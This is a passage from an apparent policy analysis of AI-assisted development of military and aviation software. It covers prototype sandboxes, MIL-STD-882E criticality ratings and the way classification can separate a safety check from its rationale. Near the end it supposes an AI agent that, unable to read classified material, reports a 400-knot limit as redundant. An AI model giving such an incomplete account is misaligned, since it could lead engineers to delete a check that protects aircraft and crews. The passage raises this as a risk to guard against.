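Much of the visible activity involves office software and general AI services rather than flight controls. The Department of the Air Force's *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025) asked companies about AI-assisted coding for applications on Salesforce and ServiceNow, two commercial platforms for office work. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's general AI service, had 1.7 million users by July 2026. That figure covers all kinds of work, so it does not show how many people write weapons software with AI.

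A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that rigorous assurance processes will stop crewed aircraft and vehicles from benefiting directly from AI-accelerated development. It proposes isolated software areas on board, where engineers can test prototypes on real data but cannot change anything. Successful prototypes would then enter the formal process.

That would keep experimental code away from the controls, but it would also postpone the questions about each check. The American instruction similarly exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, an AI-written prototype may contain hundreds of checks that don't trace to any requirement, and the engineers who must make it comply may not know how it was written. They will be under the most pressure to delete unexplained checks when those checks start to matter.

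The boundary between office and flight software isn't always clear. The A400M lost its engine data during a software installation on the ground. A logistics program that tracks how long a rotor blade can safely stay in service never controls the aircraft, but deleting its range check could leave a worn-out blade in use. MIL-STD-882E covers such a program because it rates a function by its effect on an accident. Influential software with catastrophic consequences gets index 3, which still requires safety testing and analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. A team that skips the rating because the program is labelled "logistics" would miss these requirements.

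### When the reason is secret

Military secrecy can also separate a check from the reason for it. None of these sources documents an accident caused this way, but the American rules show how one could happen.

Suppose the 400-knot limit comes from a classified analysis of the aircraft's structure, but the developer works on an unclassified network where the code contains only the number. Under the instruction, the military's organisations are to share code while respecting classification and "need to know", so the developer may be able to change the limit without being allowed to read the reason for it.

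Sharing code can remove the rationale for a check. Before release, the instruction requires teams to strip sensitive data from the code, its documentation, issue reports and commit history, which is where developers usually record their reasons. A team that reuses the cleaned code could therefore receive a check without the explanation it had in the original project.

An AI tool may have access to even less information than the developer. Staff may enter non-public code or documentation into a generative AI service only if the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. Code.mil advises keeping AI output away from classified data until teams have tested the safeguards for that kind of data. An agent could therefore search every file it is permitted to read, find no reason for the limit and report that the check looks redundant, although the reason may be in material it cannot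 read.

The team can't copy the secret into a comment, but it could write an unclassified note such as "Limit comes from a restricted analysis. The flight controls safety office must approve any change". A security officer must first confirm that the note doesn't reveal the secret. The person who approves the change needs clearance to read the analysis, because an independent reviewer without that clearance can check the code but can't judge whether the aircraft still needs the limit.
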